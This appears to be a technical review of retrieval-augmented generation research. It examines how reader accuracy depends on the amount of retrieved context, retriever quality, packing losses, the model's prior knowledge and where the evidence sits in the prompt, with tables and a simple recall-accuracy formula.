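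With e5, accuracy rose at first and then either fell sharply or levelled off, depending on the reader. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or slipped slightly. The same contrast appeared on PopQA, a second question set, where recall was 0.85 for e5 and 0.57 for BM25. The better retriever therefore produced the sharper decline, though not necessarily worse answers overall.

There are two plausible reasons for this. A good retriever finds the evidence early, so passages further down its list add little, while a weak one is still finding missing evidence at rank 30 or 40. The passages a good retriever returns by mistake are also more likely to resemble the evidence. Such passages, called hard negatives, are a form of competing text.

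Jin and colleagues tested the second reason directly. They gave each reader one passage with the answer and a growing number of passages without it, chosen by different retrievers or at random. Accuracy generally fell as the number grew, and fell more when the passages came from a stronger retriever. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. This was a fixed-evidence test, so missing evidence cannot explain the difference. The test is somewhat artificial because it includes only one useful passage, whereas real searches often return several.

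They also argue that irrelevant passages misled the readers, since accuracy stayed below recall at every setting. This argument is weaker, because a small model will sometimes fail even when given only the right passage, and a strict marking rule will reject some good answers. Without a score for the readers on the evidence alone, we cannot tell how much of the gap between recall and accuracy came from the other passages.

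The inputs were fairly short. The 40 passages that filled Gemma 2 9B's window came to about 8,000 tokens, and most of the Databricks models were still improving at that length. When Jin and colleagues trained models on questions paired with retrieved passages, including unhelpful ones, their accuracy curves were generally flatter than those of the standard chat versions. Input length alone therefore doesn't determine how steeply accuracy falls, though the training may have worked by changing how the models distribute their attention.

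### Saturation with very little text

*On the Influence of Context Size and Model Choice in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Vladika and Matthes, 2025) studied questions that need an answer of a few sentences. Its main test set has 1,130 biomedical questions, each with a reference answer that experts wrote from selected passages of research abstracts. The eight readers were models available in June 2024. One score was entailment, a separate model's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how fully the generated answer implies the reference answer.

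In the hardest version, the retriever had to search 10.6 million abstracts. Two readers took part, with these entailment scores when an embedding model did the search:

| Snippets | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.9 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 27.6 |
| 15 | 26.9 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 27.6 | 31.9 |
| 30 | 27.5 | 31.5 |

GPT-4o's scores here show a cold start much more clearly than anything in FAB-Bench. With up to ten snippets, both models did worse than with no retrieval. Vladika and Matthes attribute this to the prompt, which told the models to answer from the context, so that poor snippets displaced better knowledge from training. When asked what the plant compound taraxasterol does in rheumatoid arthritis, Mixtral correctly mentioned anti-inflammatory effects without snippets, but with three snippets it replied that the context contained no direct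 information. Bad retrieval combined with an instruction to rely on it produces this kind of cold start, but does not explain why the scores jump so abruptly between 10 and 15 snippets, which also happens with BM25.

Vladika and Matthes report that the curve levels off and then declines slightly, which they attribute to noise and to models overlooking the middle of long prompts. The decline between 20 and 30 snippets is at most half a point, too little to interpret. The inputs were also short. In their smaller retrieval test a snippet was a single sentence, and if the same was true here, 30 snippets came to roughly 1,000 tokens, half the smallest budget in the Databricks sweep. At that length, attention dilution can hardly explain the curve's shape.

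The quality of the snippets mattered more than their number. Mixtral scored 29.4 with no snippets, 36.5 with one selected by experts, and 50.7 with up to ten, compared with about 32 with retrieved snippets. This curve also flattens, partly because only about a third of the questions have ten expert-selected snippets, so the larger settings added nothing for the rest.

### Retrieved passages in their original order

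*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compares elaborate retrieval systems with a simple one called DOS RAG (for "document's original structure"). DOS RAG retrieves chunks of up to 100 tokens by similarity and then puts them back in document order, whereas the standard method leaves them in order of similarity. Both supply the same chunks, so any difference in accuracy comes from the order.

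QuALITY, one of their test sets, has 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts of 2K to 8K tokens. The table gives the percentage of right answers at each budget.

| Token budget | GPT-4o, document order | GPT-4o, similarity order | GPT-4o mini, document order | GPT-4o mini, similarity order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| 1K | 81.7 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 71.3 |
| 1.5K | 84.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
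| 2K | 86.4 | 82.8 | 77.1 | 74.7 |
| 4K | 88.9 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 75.9 |
| 8K | 90.4 | 85.9 | 81.2 | 76.6 |
| Whole document | 91.2 | – | 81.0 | – |

With GPT-4o and passages in document order, successive doublings of the context from 500 tokens to 8K added 7.6, 4.7, 2.5 and 1.5 points. Each gain is a little over half the previous one, so the score is leveling off rather than growing logarithmically, and it does not decline. Giving GPT-4o the whole document, 5.8K tokens on average, worked best of all. With GPT-4o mini, the whole document tied with DOS RAG at 8K.

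The results at 8K also show how much order matters. The average document is shorter than that budget, so both methods gave the model most of the text, but in similarity order GPT-4o scored 5.3 points below its result on the intact document. Some of what looks like a limit on using more context may therefore come from reading the text in scrambled order, an effect that standard retrieval sweeps include but don't measure.

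A second test set, from a collection called ∞Bench, has 229 multiple-choice questions about novels that average 184K tokens. Retrieval had to leave most of each novel out, and here the curves did turn down. These are the scores for document order:

| Token budget | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5K | 75.6 | 68.9 |
| 5K | 85.9 | 78.9 |
| 10K | 90.0 | 84.1 |
| 20K | 91.4 | 83.6 |
| 30K | 93.1 | 82.5 |
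| 40K | 91.9 | 81.6 |

Laitenberger and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's later peak as a sign that it can use a longer context than GPT-4o mini. That may be right, but GPT-4o's drop after 30K was fewer than three questions. GPT-4o mini lost about six questions between 10K and 40K, in three successive steps, which is better evidence of a real decline. They report a standard deviation over five runs, usually below one point, but every run used the same 229 questions, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the result would change with different ones.

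GPT-4o mini's peak also varies. With passages in similarity order, its ∞Bench score was highest at 30K, though it never exceeded 77.8. On NarrativeQA, a set of more than 10,000 questions about books and film scripts, its score was flat from 20K to 40K. The document, the question type and the order of the passages all seem to affect where a given reader model peaks.

Small question sets are a problem throughout this literature. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which tried to reproduce earlier findings with newer models, tested repeated random subsets of questions and found that small sets could hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. It also re-examined an industry experiment and traced discrepancies to that experiment's small number of topics and its use of language models as judges. Two of the three Databricks test sets have 150 questions or fewer.

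### A formula that includes context length

Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, tried to express the benefit of context in an equation. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from quantities such as the amount of computation used in training. Montgomery and colleagues added the length of the prompt:

$$P = \left[1 - e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\left[1 - e^{-B(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right] S(n)$$

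Here $P$ is performance, $C$ is the training computation and $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The other letters in the brackets are constants fitted to the data. Each bracket rises towards 1 and flattens. Because the brackets are multiplied, a weak model gains little from more context, and a strong model has little advantage if the context is too short. The last factor, $S(n)$, is close to 1 while the prompt fits within the model's context limit and falls to almost 0 beyond it.

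The exponent $\beta$ controls how the context curve begins. When $\beta$ is below 1, the curve is steepest at the start, and when it is above 1, the curve starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. One equation can therefore describe both early saturation and a cold start. The fitted values were 0.56 for arithmetic, 1.12 for common-sense questions and 2.97 for translation.

The formula fits the data well. The data came from 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters and context limits from 4K to 128K tokens, on 65,500 test items. The average error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. When Montgomery and colleagues refitted the formula using only prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, it still predicted the results for longer prompts, with errors of 0.017 for arithmetic, 0.067 for common sense and 0.006 for translation.

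This context, however, consisted of up to 511 solved examples of the same task, placed before the question, rather than retrieved text. Every extra example is relevant by design, and the researchers state that the formula assumes added context stays relevant. Retrieved chunks come in ranked order, so they tend to become less useful as the budget grows. Up to the context limit, the formula's curve can only rise or flatten, so it cannot produce the decline that Jin and colleagues found.

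In the same study, Montgomery and colleagues checked their extended models with RULER, a set of synthetic tests in which a model must find or combine information in a long input. The 13-billion-parameter model with a 128K limit scored 0.819 at 4K, 0.484 at 32K and 0.163 at 128K, although the formula predicts improvement over that whole range. When the context held examples instead, the models did improve before levelling off. To apply the formula to retrieval, one would have to replace $n$ with a measure of the evidence retrieved and add a term for any harm from the rest of the text.

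### Newer models at budgets up to about 70K tokens

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the steep declines in answer quality seen in 2024 have become much smaller for strong reader models, provided the retrieved context contains the evidence. None of these experiments repeats the full Databricks sweep with the newest models, so this conclusion rests on several partial tests.

*Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026) comes closest to a sweep of context sizes. Its retrieval system drew on archives of 68K to 71K tokens. Accuracy was 64.0% with 8K tokens of context, 69.7% with 16K and 67.4% with 32K. Improvements between 1K and 4K were statistically significant, but differences beyond 8K were not. The percentages are consistent with a test of 89 questions, which would make the drop from 16K to 32K a difference of two questions. In a separate condition where the evidence was always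 present, the reader model scored 69.7% on the evidence alone and 74.2% on the full archive. The difference was not significant, but there was no sign that the roughly 70K tokens of surrounding text lowered accuracy.

*ChronoDossier* (2026) gave a GPT model and a Claude Sonnet model either a full dossier about an invented person or passages retrieved from it. When the dossiers grew from 1,000 to 10,000 words (about 13K tokens), both models' scores fell by about 4 points with the full text, and by 26 and 34 points with retrieved passages. The top three passages included the right phase of the person's life for every question that had a phase label, so the retriever was searching roughly the right part of the dossier. For these models, supplying too little text lowered scores far more than supplying too much.

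*VELD-QA* (2026) supports the same conclusion for questions about scanned pages. The system retrieved three pages for each question. When these included all the evidence, several Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points below their results on the evidence pages alone. When a needed page was missing, the gap was 35 to 39 points. Two Gemini models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 19.9 and 25.9 points even with all the evidence. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Three pages are a short input, so the loss has little to do with tens of thousands of tokens.

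Longer context still measurably lowered scores in one test of a 2026 model. *TAEC* (2026) kept the retrieved pages fixed, always including the one with the answer, and added unrelated text. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.8% with no added text, 74.8% with 16K tokens of it and 73.6% with 32K. Most of the loss came with the first 16K. A loss of 5 points matters for some applications, but it is small compared with the loss from a missing page in *VELD-QA*.

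Smaller models still reach their limit early. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about public health guidance, and most did best with three to five chunks. Only Llama 3.3 70B improved further with ten, and only slightly. But one chunk was enough to beat every model's best score without retrieval, so these questions may need little evidence.

Harder searches can require far more retrieved text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) used questions based on NoLiMa, a test that avoids shared wording between a question and the text that answers it. The retriever had to return 920 lines, about 217,000 characters or 54,000 tokens, to be sure of including two facts hidden in a text of a million characters. On such questions, answer quality could keep rising well past the point where it levels off on Natural Questions.

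### Inputs of 128K to a million tokens

Scores on very long inputs measure something different and do not predict performance at 16K or 32K tokens. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), an independent leaderboard from Stanford, tested models from five companies on inputs of up to 128K tokens. It covers only one length, so it gives no curve, but it shows how much scores depend on the task. GPT-4.1, the best model overall, scored 0.88 on questions whose answer lies in one passage and 0.70 on questions that combine several, in both cases among many irrelevant passages. MRCR, a test from OpenAI, hides several near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the text of one of them, such as the sixth riddle about cars. GPT-4.1 scored 0.214 on it, and no model scored above 0.256.

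Models' scores differed widely on inputs of 512K to 1M tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post from March, collects results from company reports and Context Arena, an independent leaderboard. Anthropic reported 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google reported 16.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Context Arena gave Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 32.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.0%, which Anthropic called "a qualitative shift" in how much context a model can use. Newer models have come out since, so these figures describe early 2026.

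The old Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to contradict this, because its score in the Databricks sweep barely fell, from 0.633 at 256K tokens to 0.609 at 2 million. The tasks explain much of the difference. On Natural Questions, the retriever nearly always ranked the evidence among its first few chunks. If the chunks were in rank order, the answer was still near the start of a 2-million-token prompt, and the model could ignore nearly everything after it. In MRCR, the target can be anywhere in the prompt, among several close imitations.

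### The studies compared

| Study | Range tested | Readers | Shape of the curve | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | 2K–125K tokens; Gemini 1.5 to 2M | 20 models from 2023–24 | Rise, then fall for most; near-plateau for the best | 4K–16K for most open models; 32K–96K for the best commercial ones |
| Jin and colleagues | Up to about 8K tokens for Gemma 2 9B, more for readers with larger windows | Four models from 2024 | Rise, then fall or plateau with e5; mostly rising with BM25 | Before the largest setting with e5; often at the largest with BM25 |
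| Vladika and Matthes | 0–30 retrieved snippets | GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B | Dip, jump, then flat | 15–30 snippets |
| Laitenberger and colleagues, QuALITY | 500–8K tokens and whole documents | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Saturating, no decline | 8K or the whole document |
| Laitenberger and colleagues, ∞Bench | 1.5K–40K tokens | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Rise, then slight fall | 30K (GPT-4o), 10K (GPT-4o mini) |
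| Montgomery and colleagues | Up to 511 solved examples, not retrieved text | 12 versions of Llama 2 | Saturating | None before the context limit |
| *Healthier LLMs* | 1–10 chunks | Mostly smaller open models | Early rise, then flat or falling | 3–5 chunks for most |
| *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* | 1K tokens to full archives of about 70K | One retrieval system | Rise, then flat | Plateau from 8K–16K |
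| *TAEC* | 0–32K tokens of added unrelated text | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Slow fall, evidence fixed | No added text |

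## Why do the gains shrink as more text is retrieved?

Most of the curves in these experiments climb steeply at small budgets and then flatten. They would flatten even with a perfect reader, because the retriever puts its best chunks first and each further chunk is less likely to hold evidence that the prompt still lacks. A reader that handles long inputs badly could also cause flattening.

### How recall grows with the budget

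When each question depends on a single passage, the recall gained from the tenth chunk equals the share of questions whose evidence first appears at rank ten. These shares cannot add up to more than one across all ranks, so the gains must eventually shrink with any retriever. They shrink early with a good retriever because it finds most of the evidence in the top ranks. The questions still without evidence at rank 60 are the ones the retriever handles worst, so the chunk at rank 61 is unlikely to contain it either.

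Leng and colleagues measured recall at every budget in the Databricks sweep. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows the recall gained on FinanceBench per added chunk, in percentage points.

| Token budget | Chunks | Natural Questions | DocsQA (Databricks platform) | FinanceBench | FinanceBench gain per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 1 | 0.845 | 0.547 | 0.097 | 9.7 |
| 4K | 5 | 0.992 | 0.856 | 0.287 | 4.8 |
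| 8K | 13 | 1.0 | 0.906 | 0.493 | 2.6 |
| 16K | 29 | 1.0 | 0.957 | 0.603 | 0.7 |
| 32K | 61 | 1.0 | 0.978 | 0.764 | 0.5 |
| 64K | 125 | 1.0 | 0.986 | 0.856 | 0.14 |
| 96K | 189 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.916 | 0.09 |
| 128K | 253 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.916 | 0 |

Leng and colleagues put the saturation points at 8K for Natural Questions, 96K for DocsQA and 128K for FinanceBench, although their FinanceBench figure stops rising at 96K. The DocsQA point is less impressive than it sounds, because at 32K the retriever had already found the evidence for about 136 of the 139 questions, and the next 128 chunks added only two more. On FinanceBench, recall stayed at 0.916 even with 381 chunks, so the retriever missed some of the evidence at every budget they tried.

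FinanceBench recall rose by 0.11 to 0.21 each time the budget doubled between 2K and 32K. If a reader's accuracy followed recall, its curve would look roughly logarithmic over that range. The retriever alone can therefore produce that shape, although Qian and colleagues credited DeepSeek's supposedly logarithmic curve in FAB-Bench to the model's skill at filtering noise.

Extra recall can improve answers even when most of the added text is useless. *AuthTrace* (2026), a test on collections of writing by single authors, raised the number of retrieved chunks from 5 to 10 and then 15. Evidence precision, the share of supplied text that was useful, fell at each step, while answer correctness kept rising. Across the systems in its main comparison, correctness correlated strongly with evidence recall (0.96), but its correlation with evidence precision was weak and statistically indistinguishable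 from zero.

### Separating the retriever from the reader

A simple formula shows how retrieval and reading combine:

$$A = r\,u + (1 - r)\,b$$

Here $A$ is accuracy and $r$ is recall, the chance that the evidence is in the prompt. The reader's accuracy is $u$ when the evidence is present and $b$ when it is missing. Rearranging the formula gives $A = b + r(u - b)$, so each extra point of recall adds $u - b$ points of accuracy.

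The numbers in the next table are invented. Recall takes the same values in every column, and $b$ is always 0.2. In the third column, the reader uses the evidence equally well at every length ($u = 0.9$). In the fifth, it uses the evidence less well as the prompt grows. The last column keeps $u$ at 0.9 but is for questions that each need three separate pieces of evidence. Each piece is found independently with probability $r$, so $r^3$ replaces $r$.

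| Token budget | $r$ | Accuracy, $u$ fixed | Falling $u$ | Accuracy, falling $u$ | Accuracy, three pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.40 | 0.480 | 0.90 | 0.480 | 0.245 |
| 8K | 0.60 | 0.620 | 0.88 | 0.608 | 0.351 |
| 16K | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.688 | 0.495 |
| 32K | 0.85 | 0.795 | 0.80 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| 64K | 0.90 | 0.830 | 0.74 | 0.686 | 0.710 |

With $u$ fixed, successive doublings add 0.140, 0.105, 0.070 and 0.035 to accuracy, so the gains shrink even though the reader doesn't get worse as the context grows. With $u$ falling, accuracy peaks at 32K and then declines, although the reader has been getting worse since 8K. Rising recall outweighs the reader's decline until recall has nearly stopped growing. A peak at 32K therefore doesn't mean that a reader performs well up to 32K.

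When a question needs three pieces, the gains from successive doublings of the budget are 0.106, 0.144, 0.135 and 0.080. They grow before they shrink, which gives the S-shape of a cold start, again with a reader that never changes. The S-shape appears only when each step doubles the budget. Per thousand added tokens, the same gains shrink from the beginning. The retriever, the reader and the type of question can each change a curve's shape, so the shape alone cannot identify the cause.

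Retrieval may therefore have contributed to the cold start that Qian and colleagues saw in Gemini's curve, since nearly half of their questions needed several documents. But all the models used the same retriever and questions, so retrieval alone cannot explain why their curves differed.

### Questions that need several pieces

Real retrievers also often find something useful without finding everything. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tests retrieval on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each question depends on two to four facts from different articles. Over 2,255 questions, the retriever found at least one needed fact for 33% of questions with one chunk, 66% with four, 82% with ten and 98% with 50. It found all the needed facts for 0%, 8%, 19% and 57%, respectively.

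Three models then answered 50 of these questions at six retrieval settings, and again with a prompt of about 58,000 tokens that held every relevant article and 20 others. These scores allow a rough check of the formula. In the table below, the second number in each pair comes from the formula. Here $r$ is the share of questions that had all their facts, and $u$ is the model's score on the full articles (0.82 for GPT-5, 0.80 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). The value of $b$ is the best fit to each model's six scores (0.55, 0.29 and 0.22, in the same order).

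| Chunks | Tokens, roughly | Facts found | Questions with all facts | GPT-5, measured / formula | Gemini 3 Flash, measured / formula | Claude Sonnet 4.5, measured / formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1K | 36% | 14% | 58 / 59 | 38 / 36 | 24 / 29 |
| 10 | 2.6K | 50% | 28% | 60 / 63 | 44 / 43 | 36 / 35 |
| 25 | 6.4K | 68% | 44% | 70 / 67 | 50 / 51 | 38 / 42 |
| 50 | 13K | 76% | 58% | 72 / 71 | 58 / 58 | 56 / 49 |
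| 100 | 26K | 84% | 64% | 74 / 72 | 58 / 62 | 58 / 52 |
| 200 | 51K | 96% | 90% | 78 / 79 | 70 / 75 | 68 / 63 |

The largest prediction error is about 7 points, roughly the standard error of a single score on 50 questions. Changes in recall can therefore account for most of the rise, and there is no strong evidence that these three readers used the evidence less well as the prompt grew. The check is lenient, though, because $b$ comes from the same scores it helps to predict, and a slowly falling $u$ would probably fit about as well.

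The assumption that the retriever finds each piece independently is also only approximately true. With 50 chunks, it found 76% of the facts overall and all the facts for 58% of questions, which matches 0.76 squared. With ten chunks, the square is 0.25 and the actual share was 0.28. Since some of these questions need three or four facts, independence would predict less than the square. The retriever therefore tends to find a question's facts together, and the invented column with three independent pieces is somewhat pessimistic.

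Weaker readers fit the formula less well. In a larger sample of 200 questions, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 75.5% on the full articles but only 51% with 200 chunks. If the retriever found all the facts for about 90% of those questions too, a fixed $u$ would predict a score of at least 68%. The model used evidence much less effectively in retrieved fragments than in whole articles. The fragments differ from the articles in several ways, including their order and the amount of competing text.

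Repeated searching does not remove the retrieval problem either. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) tested a search agent that tracks which requirements of a question it has yet to meet. The agent could search up to 15 times and read up to 128,000 tokens in total, but missing evidence was still the most common cause of failure on questions that chain four facts together.

### Evidence lost on the way to the prompt

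Recall normally measures what the retriever returned, but the reader may receive less. When a system retrieves more text than its budget allows, it has to decide what to leave out, a step called packing. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) checked whether the answer was still in the prompt after packing.

The test used HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and a small reader model with 3 billion parameters. Several packing methods each selected up to 160 tokens, or about 120 words, from the same retrieved text. Bala looked only at cases where the retriever had returned every needed paragraph. In 27% of them, the answer no longer appeared in the packed prompt. The reader's F1 score was 0.61 when the answer remained in the prompt and 0.20 when it did not, and its exact match scores were 0.50 and 0.11, respectively.

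Across these cases, recall was perfect in the retriever's output but only 0.73 in the prompt. With $u = 0.61$ and $b = 0.20$, the formula gives an average F1 of 0.50 at a recall of 0.73, compared with 0.61 at perfect recall. The gap is probably a little smaller, because Bala notes that some of the missing answers were present but worded differently, and the questions whose answers dropped out may also have been harder.

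Two further tests address that second problem by changing the packing for the same questions. Bala compressed the retrieved text with LLMLingua-2, a tool that deletes words it rates as unimportant. The share of prompts containing the answer was 24 percentage points lower than with Bala's own packing method, and F1 was 0.125 lower. Deleting words also makes the remaining text harder to read, so the lost answers may not explain the whole drop in F1. On a second question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bala's method put more of the needed documents into the prompt than a simpler method did, but the answer appeared no more often and F1 did not improve.

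A budget of 160 tokens is smaller than one chunk in the Databricks pipeline, so the 27% is weak evidence about prompts of 32K tokens, where packing has far less to discard. But large systems also remove near-duplicates, limit the number of chunks per document and trim text that overflows the window, so $r$ is best measured on the final prompt. If packing discards evidence, a system's accuracy can level off while its recall figures are still rising.

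### Why better retrievers peak earlier

When the reader uses evidence less well in longer prompts, the best budget depends on how quickly the retriever finds it. The formula gives the change in accuracy from one budget to the next:

$$\Delta A = \Delta r\,(u' - b) + r\,\Delta u$$

Here $\Delta r$ and $\Delta u$ are the changes in recall and in the reader's use of the evidence, $r$ is recall before the increase, and $u'$ is the reader's accuracy after the increase when the evidence is present. The first term is the gain on questions whose evidence is newly retrieved, and the second is the loss on questions whose evidence was already retrieved. In the invented example with falling $u$, the gain from 32K to 64K is 0.027 and the loss is 0.051.

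With a stronger retriever, retrieving more text helps less because little evidence is left to find, and it does more harm because more questions already have their evidence and their answers can get worse. Suppose a better retriever had recall of 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 at the same five budgets, with the same falling $u$. Accuracy would be 0.795, 0.826, 0.818, 0.782 and 0.729. The peak moves from 32K to 8K and the decline becomes steeper, but accuracy is still higher than with the weaker retriever at every budget. Jin and colleagues found this kind of sharper decline with their stronger retriever, e5.

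Killingback, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that accuracy peaked with fewer passages when the retriever was better. They tested readers of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on passages of about 100 words. On Natural Questions, accuracy with BM25, which matches words, was still improving at five passages, the most they tried. With ColBERT, a stronger retriever that compares texts token by token, accuracy peaked at about three. With their own retriever, which was stronger still, readers generally did best with one or two.

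They similarly argue that once a strong retriever has ranked the relevant document first, further documents add mostly noise. They did not test this separately, and five short passages total fewer than 700 tokens. Their own reader had also been trained on one to three documents at a time, which may have contributed to its poor results with four or five.

A good retriever also helps when the model decides for itself how much to search. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of research agents, replacing BM25 with a stronger embedding model raised accuracy for every agent. The agents also tended to make fewer searches and use fewer tokens.

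### What the model already knows

Retrieval improves accuracy less when $b$ is higher. With $u = 0.9$, raising recall from 0.4 to 0.9 adds 0.35 to accuracy if $b$ is 0.2, but only 0.10 if $b$ is 0.7. So even with the same retriever and the same reading skill, a model that already knows most of the answers will start high and have a nearly flat curve, which could be mistaken for early saturation.

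Knowledge from training is only one source of $b$. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort questions by whether the supplied text contained enough information to reach a plausible answer. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of a difficult set of 115 examples. The best models of the time still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

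Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these answers, but many remained after they removed the questions that the models could answer without documents. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In others, the text supplied part of the answer and the model knew the rest. For example, one question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, and the retrieved text listed the actresses but not their sitcom roles. Partial evidence may also explain GPT-5's high fitted $b$ of 0.55 on the news questions. Of those 50 questions, 37 asked for a comparison or the order of events, which a model can often guess from half the facts.

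The obvious estimate of $b$, a model's score without documents, can be too high or too low because models behave differently when given text. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while the share for Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. A model that attempts more questions will get some of them right, which raises $b$ above its score without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are from 2024, and newer models may decline more or less often.

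Misleading text can push $b$ the other way. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions it had answered correctly with no documents, this time adding passages that conflicted with the right answer. Accuracy fell from 100%, by construction, to between 20% and 32% on three test sets. With a special training method, the same model kept 66% to 90% of its correct answers, so training can reduce the damage. Ordinary retrieval errors are usually less misleading than these passages, but Vladika and Matthes found a milder version of the effect, with GPT-4o scoring lower when given a few poor snippets than when given none.

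On private documents, $b$ can be close to zero. Li and Iwata (2026), in *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 75 questions about courses at a Japanese university. Without the syllabuses, it refused to answer 70 of them. They also asked 25 questions that the syllabuses could not answer. The model should have refused these, but it refused less often as they supplied more chunks. Accuracy on answerable questions scores refusals and wrong answers both as zero, so it can stay flat while false answers increase.

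## Does it matter where in the context the evidence sits?

Retrieval recall is the same whether the evidence is in the first chunk of a prompt or the fortieth. Models from 2023 did much better when the evidence was near the start or end of a long input than when it was in the middle, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". The difference is much smaller in most tests of large current models, and researchers still dispute the causes.

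### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, averaging roughly 1,500, 2,900 and 4,400 tokens. One passage contained the answer. The others were the passages that a retriever ranked highest among those without it, so they were competing text and not neutral filler. The team then moved the answer passage through the prompt and left the other passages as they were. An answer counted as right if it contained one of the reference answers. These are the percentages for the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16K window:

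| Place of the answer passage | 10 passages | 20 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 76.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 |
| 5th | 61.0 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| 10th | 62.5 (last) | 54.1 | 50.5 |
| 15th | – | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| 20th | – | 63.1 (last) | 51.8 |
| 25th | – | – | 54.9 |
| 30th | – | – | 63.7 (last) |

Accuracy in each column is U-shaped, falling as the answer passage moves toward the middle of the prompt and rising again toward the end. The model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly without any documents, which is better than it did at the worst positions in the longer prompts. With only the answer passage, it scored 88.6%. Even the first row is well below that, so the competing passages lowered accuracy wherever the evidence was.

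The other models had shallower or lopsided curves. With 20 passages, Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1%. LongChat-13B, an open model, scored 68.6% with the answer first but 55.0% with it last. GPT-4, tested on a sample of 500 questions, was more accurate overall but still did worst when the answer was in the middle.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the competing passages with random ones, accuracy rose, but the models still had trouble using the whole context. When they shuffled the passages and told the models so, accuracy fell slightly for evidence at the start and rose slightly for evidence elsewhere. Models may therefore expect search results in ranked order, but this explains only a little of the effect of position.

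A simpler test replaced natural-language passages with a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers (about 15,000 tokens), and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% when the pair was at the worst position in the list, but stating the question both before and after the list raised it to 100%. Repeating the question hardly changed the curve for passages, so knowing in advance what to look for did not solve that harder task.

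Liu and colleagues also gave the models up to 50 Wikipedia passages found by an ordinary retriever. Going from 20 to 50 passages raised accuracy by about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, although recall kept rising well after accuracy levelled off. They conclude that the models could not use the extra passages effectively. But accuracy would flatten somewhat even if they could. GPT-3.5-Turbo already answered more than half the questions correctly without documents, so each extra point of recall added only about a third of a point of accuracy.

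### Position tests on newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al.) repeated the 20-passage design in October 2026 with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. In Arabic, the gap was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 1.2 for GPT-5.2.

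A gap of this kind can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero even when position has no effect. If moving the evidence randomly changed the verdict on one question in ten, the gap over 500 questions would be roughly 2.3 points. The English gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are close to that. But most models' curves were U-shaped, and random variation would not repeat that shape from model to model, so a small real effect is likely.

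Li and colleagues surrounded the answer with random passages, which are easier to rule out than the retrieved passages used in 2023. Models of GPT-3.5-Turbo's generation struggled even with random passages, so the improvement is probably real, but Li and colleagues did not test retrieved ones. They also found that accuracy varied less with the answer's position when DeepSeek's models reasoned before answering.

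One of the same models did show a mid-context dip in another test. *General Decision Models* (2026) used BABILong, which scatters short invented facts through book text, with contexts of 4K to 16K tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, were all least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle, where Jev scored 80.4%. Other differences between examples may contribute to the dip, because this test grouped existing examples by the sentence's position, whereas Li and colleagues moved the same evidence.

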